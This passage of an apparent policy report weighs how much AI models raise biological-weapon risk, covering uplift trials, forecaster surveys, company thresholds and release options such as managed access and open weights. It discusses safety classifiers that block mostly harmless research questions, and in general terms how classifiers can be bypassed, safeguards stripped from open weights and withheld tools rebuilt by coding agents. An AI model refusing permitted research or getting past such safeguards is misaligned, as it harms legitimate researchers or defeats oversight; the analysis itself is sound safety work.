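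The group that accounts for most of the risk also changes. If we multiply out Righetti's central figures, people with doctorates account for roughly 70 per cent of the risk at the start, although they are fewer than one in a thousand people in the model. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for roughly 60 per cent. An analyst who looked only at today's risk could therefore choose the wrong group to test.

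Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption, which no trial would test, that the chance of people without doctorates trying doubles, because more people may attempt something they expect to work. Without that doubling, the central figures give a four- to fivefold increase in risk. The two changes compound in the model. If the graduates' laboratory success rate alone rises to 10 per cent, expected deaths increase from about 2,000 a year to somewhat under 10,000. If their chance of trying also rises to one in a million, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

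These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly risk runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI help and from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent with it, so the two ranges overlap. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model arrived at a similar increase, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This supports the estimate only modestly, because they had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers before giving their own. The estimate is more useful for showing which assumptions most affect the result than as a precise forecast.

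### Assumptions that can mislead

Multiplying the chances of passing separate steps assumes that people who pass one step are no more likely to pass the next. But a careful and persistent person is likely to do well at several. If 20 per cent of people pass each of five steps and the steps are independent, only 0.032 per cent pass all five. If the same people pass every time, 20 per cent do, which is 625 times as many. The Active Site trial showed some of this pattern, since more beginners finished the whole sequence than their success at the separate tasks would have implied. Assuming independence will therefore usually lead to an underestimate of the risk from a large, varied group.

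The risk also depends on how long people keep trying. In a survey that Righetti cites, the typical forecaster thought that about 35 per cent of people with the intent would keep working for three months and about 5 per cent for a year. Righetti's review of past plots, most of which involved other weapons, suggested that people persist longer. If most people give up early, help that saves time in the first few weeks could add more risk than better advice on a problem that arises in the sixth month.

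The worked example also assumes that every group is equally likely to try. This is probably wrong, though analysts disagree about which groups are more likely to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2026 essay that individual attackers are mostly disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might gain most from AI (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage). Righetti instead assumes that people with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as science graduates and 30 times as likely as everyone else, because they know that the option exists and have a better chance of succeeding.

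Either view would change the conclusion of the worked example. If specialists were 30 times as likely to try as novices, and trained people three times as likely, novices would account for 8 per cent of successes. If novices were ten times as likely to try as people in either of the other two groups, they would account for 82 per cent. People may also switch methods when one is too difficult, as European attackers did when they turned to knives and vehicles. A model that makes one kind of harm easier could therefore attract people who would otherwise have caused a different kind, so some of the added attempts would replace other attacks rather than increase the total.

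Applying a single uplift figure to every step is a more avoidable mistake. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain for novices on written and computer tasks, while Active Site found no significant gain in completing its core laboratory tasks. Suppose AI triples the chance of success at one of five steps and doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all five then triples, but an analyst who applied the same factor to every step would multiply it by 243. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) avoids the problem by estimating success separately for each step and each type of attacker, starting from what that attacker could do without the model. This requires many more judgements, most of which are still based on opinion because trials have covered only a few steps.

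Finally, the calculation assumes that defenders do not change their behaviour. Righetti deliberately makes this assumption to show how much new safeguards might be worth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about one possible response. The typical expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, but fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and governments required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These are opinions about safeguards that nobody had tested at that scale, but they suggest that an estimate that ignores defenders' responses can be several times too high.

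Failed attempts may also help defenders. The novices in the worked example fail about 10,000 times for each success, and each failure is a chance for somebody to notice. Specialists, who try about once in a thousand years, give far less warning.

### What forecasters made of the Active Site trial

Researchers can also ask people how a trial result would change their view of the risk, instead of building a model. In a later Forecasting Research Institute study, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The participants first predicted how many novices in the Active Site trial would complete all three core tasks.

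| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most participants expected too much of the novices and far too much of the AI. The virologists' expectations were the least accurate, which fits the idea that experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

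The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or by attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before they saw the trial results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The fall in the median was small compared with the initial disagreement, since the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed noticeably in the second survey, after participants had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts.

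The researchers then described a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded. With this fivefold uplift, the median risk of an outbreak slightly more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

The worked example helps to explain why the risk would rise so much less than the success rate. If novices account for a share *s* of the risk and become five times as likely to succeed, the total risk is multiplied by 1 + 4*s*. An increase from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent implies that *s* is about a third. The share would be smaller if the forecasters also expected such a model to help trained people. They may not have reasoned this way, but they seem to have thought that most of the risk came from sources other than novices, such as accidents or people with more training.

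Relying heavily on conditional forecasts like these would be unwise. In the institute's earlier study, the typical expert said the yearly risk would be 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. When the institute ran the later survey, after that result, the median estimate of yearly risk was still 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the participants were different and the definition of an outbreak had changed slightly, but it suggests that people may be much less alarmed by a result than they predicted. The experts also erred in both directions, underestimating progress on a written test and then overestimating its effect on laboratory work.

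### Novices or experts?

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials of novices measure the wrong people. Experts know what to ask an AI model and can spot its mistakes, so a new model will probably make them dangerous before it makes beginners dangerous. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, trained people may have had useful help for a year or more. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters were not novices. If these researchers are right, a company that waits for a trial to show uplift among novices will act too late.

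The usual reply is that novices far outnumber specialists. Specialists also have less room to improve, because someone who can already cause a harm does not need AI to do it. In the worked example, making every specialist certain to succeed would add 0.0008 successes a year, less than doubling the novices' tiny success rate would add. This reply is strong if every success does the same damage, but weaker if specialists could do much more harm. If a specialist's success were 100 times as damaging as anybody else's, specialists would account for most of the expected harm.

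The argument about timing and the reply about numbers can both be right. A developer that wants an early warning should test trained people, whereas an estimate of the total risk has to include every group. Much of the disagreement comes from using "expert" for anyone with training. The people with the most to gain may be those who have a degree and some laboratory experience but lack a particular skill. Raising the success rate of the 100,000 trained people in the worked example from 2 to 20 per cent would add 0.018 successes a year, more than five times the original total.

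METR (2026) recommends starting now to pilot designs for trials of trained people. These trials are difficult partly because a biologist with three years' experience is hardly comparable to one with twenty. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by giving each person two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's two results. Recent graduates would be a sensible first group because they are easier to recruit than senior scientists.

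## Using the estimate in a release decision

A developer that has estimated how much risk a model adds still has to decide how much is too much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for this decision, under which a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do, unlike a skill threshold, which is the skill a person needs. But the companies define many of their capability thresholds by the kind of person a model could help, so the choice of person can determine whether a model reaches the threshold.

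### Novices, graduates and experts

The table summarises the biological and chemical thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Threshold | Person who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Obtaining and using a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, access controls and security measures |
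| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Developing and using a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| OpenAI, High | A "novice", meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | Creating a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Developing a highly dangerous new threat | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

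Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do all the work on certain biological threats without a person. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

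The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework describes actors' resources instead of their training. Its biological threshold concerns help for actors with low to medium resources. Its cyberattack threshold requires enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" and doesn't specify a type of actor. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) quote this wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and point out that one model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has had no threshold for cyberattacks since February 2026, though it still tests for the ability.

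Active Site's novices had almost no laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree as an example of such a background. A trial of such inexperienced people therefore cannot show that a model is below either company's threshold.

Suppose a model raises the success rate on a safe substitute task from 1 to 2 per cent for beginners, from 5 to 25 per cent for science graduates and from 60 to 65 per cent for specialists. A company that tested only beginners would see one extra success per hundred people and might release the model without special safeguards. If it tested graduates, it would see 20 and probably decide differently. Anthropic's test is whether a model can "significantly help", and OpenAI's is whether the assistance is "meaningful", but neither framework specifies how many extra successes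 would be too many.

Anthropic has also changed which people its more demanding threshold covers. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The current threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities. A model reaches it if it could replace an expert whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, weeks before judging that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach it. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but outsiders cannot directly compare verdicts based on different definitions.

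### Acting before there is proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stronger set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for its previous models, that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make a weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. In one of its trials, people with Opus 4 had scored about two and a half times as high on a written planning task as people with only the internet. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ordinary protections.

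Waiting for proof that a model causes harm, or at least that it gives dangerous uplift, can be a bad rule. Safeguards are worth having if the chance that they are needed, multiplied by the harm they would then prevent, exceeds their cost. If that harm is 50 times the cost, a 2 per cent chance is enough to break even. A company that waited until it was 95 per cent sure would usually act far too late. Waiting for a statistically significant trial result has the same problem, because even the largest public bench trial could reliably detect only about a tripling or more of beginners' success.

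But precaution can justify almost any restriction if the assumed harm is large enough, because no test can completely rule out that a model helps somebody. The developer also runs most of the tests and decides what they mean. Anthropic loosened its security standard just before activating it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect eight days before the release and no longer required the standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. Precaution is easiest to defend when a company can reverse it with little effort, as with a filter that it can later relax.

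OpenAI took a similar step for cyberattacks in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The early warning was correct, but one case cannot show how often such warnings are false alarms.

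### Releasing a model to everyone, with safeguards

Companies usually release a model to the public with classifiers that block dangerous requests. A person who wants to misuse the model must either manage without its help or get past the classifiers, and the skill threshold depends on whichever is easier. The threshold can fall suddenly if somebody finds a weakness in the classifiers and shares it, then rise again when the company fixes it, as happened with software exploits. The company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers people have already received.

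This protection also blocks some of researchers' harmless questions. Suppose people ask a million harmless biology questions and ten dangerous ones. A classifier that blocks 1 per cent of the harmless questions and 90 per cent of the dangerous ones will block about 10,000 harmless questions and nine dangerous ones, so more than 99.9 per cent of its blocks will be mistakes.

In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If most of the removed blocks were on harmless questions, the change may have reduced safety only slightly. Researchers in the fields that are still restricted bear much of the burden, and some of them work on vaccines and other defences.

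Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI's newest monitoring system covers the training of its most capable models and Astra's use of tools. Constantin reports that the system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing required.

### Managed access

Managed access means giving a capability only to approved users or only under monitoring. Anthropic planned such a system in 2024 and proposed to assess how trustworthy each partner was and how beneficial its intended use would be. It now offers Mythos through managed access.

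Under managed access, approved users need less skill than before, but most of them are already skilled. Other people need as much as before, unless they can get the same help elsewhere. Managed access therefore works well against an unknown beginner and less well against a trained person inside a trusted institution. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns that insiders can bypass checks and monitoring. The suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed a check of professional credentials.

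The company can withdraw access from a user at any time, though the user keeps whatever they have learned. This option mainly disadvantages legitimate researchers who cannot easily prove they are trustworthy, such as those in small laboratories or without a well-known employer. For defenders who do get access, it can be better than general release, because they can use the full model while most attackers cannot.

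Managed access also achieves little if people can download a similar tool. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. That percentage is probably based on a small number of tools (8 out of 13 would give the same figure), and the classification does not mean a beginner could use them. Still, the survey found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how hard it was to get.

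### Delay

Delaying a release leaves the skill threshold unchanged for people outside the company, and the company can end the delay at any time. But defenders and researchers also go without the model, so delay can harm them more than managed access does.

A delay is useful if the company uses it, for example to build safeguards or finish a test. In August 2026 OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company was strengthening its monitoring and security. Two weeks may be enough to improve monitoring, but it is too short for a laboratory trial of beginners.

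Anthropic's policy gives the main argument against one company delaying a release on its own. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that sells AI models, and it assumes that rivals would not slow down too. It is still a reasonable objection to a long pause by one company, but a much weaker objection to a delay of a few weeks.

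### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and lowers the skill threshold as far as the model's full abilities allow. Removing the safeguards takes some skill, but one person can do it and share the result, as with malware.

Publishing a model's weights also has substantial benefits. Researchers can examine the model in detail and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. Defenders can run it on private systems without sending sensitive data to another company, and no supplier can later cut them off. Researchers and defenders lose these benefits if the developer withholds the weights, even if it offers the same model as a service.

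Anterola and colleagues account for how a model is released by applying a multiplier to the harm it adds. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. Suppose that a model would add 0.01 successful attacks a year through a public service. If the multiplier were 0.2 for restricted access and 3 for open weights, the model would add 0.002 and 0.03 attacks a year, respectively.

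These multipliers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative, and found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical limit. A yearly figure also leaves out how long the risk lasts. If a company noticed the problem after one year, it could end managed access, and the release would have added 0.002 expected attacks. The open model would keep adding 0.03 a year until defences improved or something better replaced it.

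### Marginal risk and many small steps

Help that people could already find in a library should not count against releasing a model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that decisions about open models should depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. An analyst using their framework identifies a specific threat, then assesses how serious it was before the release and how well existing defences dealt with it. After that, the analyst assesses what the open model adds and how easily defenders could respond. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research could not answer these questions for most kinds of misuse.

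Their approach is a sensible guard against exaggerated claims, and trials with an internet-only control group follow the same logic. But the result depends on what counts as already existing. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, many small changes can each look negligible but add up to a large one.

Suppose each new model makes beginners 15 per cent more likely to succeed than the last. After five releases they are twice as likely to succeed, and after ten, four times as likely. Trials would not detect the individual steps. A trial would need more than 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent rise from 6.6 per cent, the success rate of Active Site's internet-only group.

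A fixed comparison date avoids this problem. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. But a fixed date can make a single release look more important than it is. If ten other models already give the same help, withholding the eleventh changes little, however much the ten have added since 2021. An analyst should therefore estimate both the total risk added since a fixed date, to judge how much new defence is needed, and the marginal risk, to judge what this release would change.

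OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can go in one step. But if every company adopted this clause, each could relax its safeguards to just above those of a less careful rival, and the least careful company would largely determine everyone's standard.

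### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model's weights delays wide access to its abilities until somebody publishes an equally capable open model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the lag may not have shrunk as much as they suggest. Both estimates concern general ability, and the lag could be longer or shorter for biology or hacking. The lag can change within a year, so a developer needs a recent estimate of the lag for the ability it is worried about.

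Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely is unrealistic because reproducing it becomes cheaper. She wants governments and companies to use the buffer to prepare for the capability's spread.

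OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar idea, the "defender's window", a period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The company wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get the same abilities. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this because it sells models that defenders would use, but the reasoning does not depend on who makes the models.

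The value of the time depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw. Once attackers have such a model, they do 100 units of harm a month if no system has been fixed, and proportionally less as defenders fix systems. The table shows the total harm done until every system is fixed.

| Invented case | Systems fixed each month | Defenders' head start | Total harm |
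|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 10% | None | 550 |
| Only defenders get it at first | 10% | 3 months | 280 |
| Only defenders get it at first | 10% | 6 months | 100 |
| Nobody gets it for 6 months | 10% | None | 550, starting 6 months later |
| Everyone gets the model at once | 2% | None | 2,550 |
| Only defenders get it at first | 2% | 6 months | 1,980 |

If open models trail by six months, withholding a model gives defenders at most six months. If they use that time to fix 10 per cent of systems a month, they prevent 82 per cent of the harm. If they can fix only 2 per cent a month, they prevent 22 per cent of the harm, which is slightly more harm prevented in absolute terms because there was so much more to prevent. If nobody has the model or prepares for it during the delay, the same harm arrives later.

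Biology is probably closer to the slower case, since new vaccines and laws on DNA orders can take years. A lag of a few months is too short for that work, so defenders would have to start long before a dangerous model appeared. The lag is also only an upper limit on the time defenders gain from withholding a model, because a thief could steal the weights or a rival could offer a similar model as a service with weak safeguards.

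### Whether agents can rebuild what developers withhold

Somebody might also rebuild a withheld tool. This matters most for specialised biological models, which learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences and mainly help people who are already experts. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a GovAI blog post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful versions of these models. If so, restricting access to the original would protect against misuse only until a good enough agent became widely available.

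Some evidence already suggests that experts can partly undo one kind of restriction. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the sequences of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later used further training to restore a modest amount of the missing ability. Those researchers were experts, so the result provides little evidence about what novices could do.

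In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether coding agents can rebuild withheld biological tools. The implications of a test like this depend on the skill of the person directing the agent. If an agent can rebuild a tool for someone who cannot check its work, managed access to that tool will not keep novices out for long. If a specialist has to choose the data and correct the agent's mistakes, managed access still protects against most people, though not against the experts who could use the tool best. The copy's accuracy also matters, because a program that runs may be much less accurate than the original. Even a perfect copy would do only the computer work, and its user would still have to do the laboratory work.

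### What to monitor, and when to decide again

After a release, the developer should first check that its safeguards are on. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its safeguards sometimes were not. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on the risk as a result. The 133 million exchanges are not a count of attempted misuse, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But an estimate that assumes a working filter is wrong wherever the filter is missing, even if nobody has exploited the gap.

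The developer should also record who tries to misuse the model, as far as it can tell. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Legitimate research can look similar, so the announcement does not establish that the scientists intended harm, but it is a good reason to monitor trained users as well as novices. A count of blocked accounts cannot provide a rate of misuse, for the same reasons that a count of detected crimes cannot provide a crime rate.

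OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people may later build better tools around the model. Its framework also requires a new assessment if the company changes how it offers a model in a way that makes the earlier assessment out of date, for example by letting users train the model further or by publishing the weights.

A developer should write down before release what would make it reconsider, because afterwards it will have customers to lose. At least these events should reopen the decision:

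- Somebody finds a reliable way past a safeguard, or the company learns that one was not working.
- A new trial finds more uplift than the estimate assumed, or finds it in a group that nobody had tested.
- The company plans to add tools, allow further training or publish the weights.
- An open model reaches the same level on the ability that the company is restricting.
- An attack or a serious attempt involves people, or a kind of help, that the estimate left out.

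The new decision could be less strict. If an equally capable open model appears, restricting the original may no longer prevent much misuse, while defenders will need good tools more than before. Better evidence might also show that a filter blocks many researchers but hardly any dangerous requests.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it has far fewer ways to act if it later changes its decision about the release. It therefore needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand, including tests of what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.
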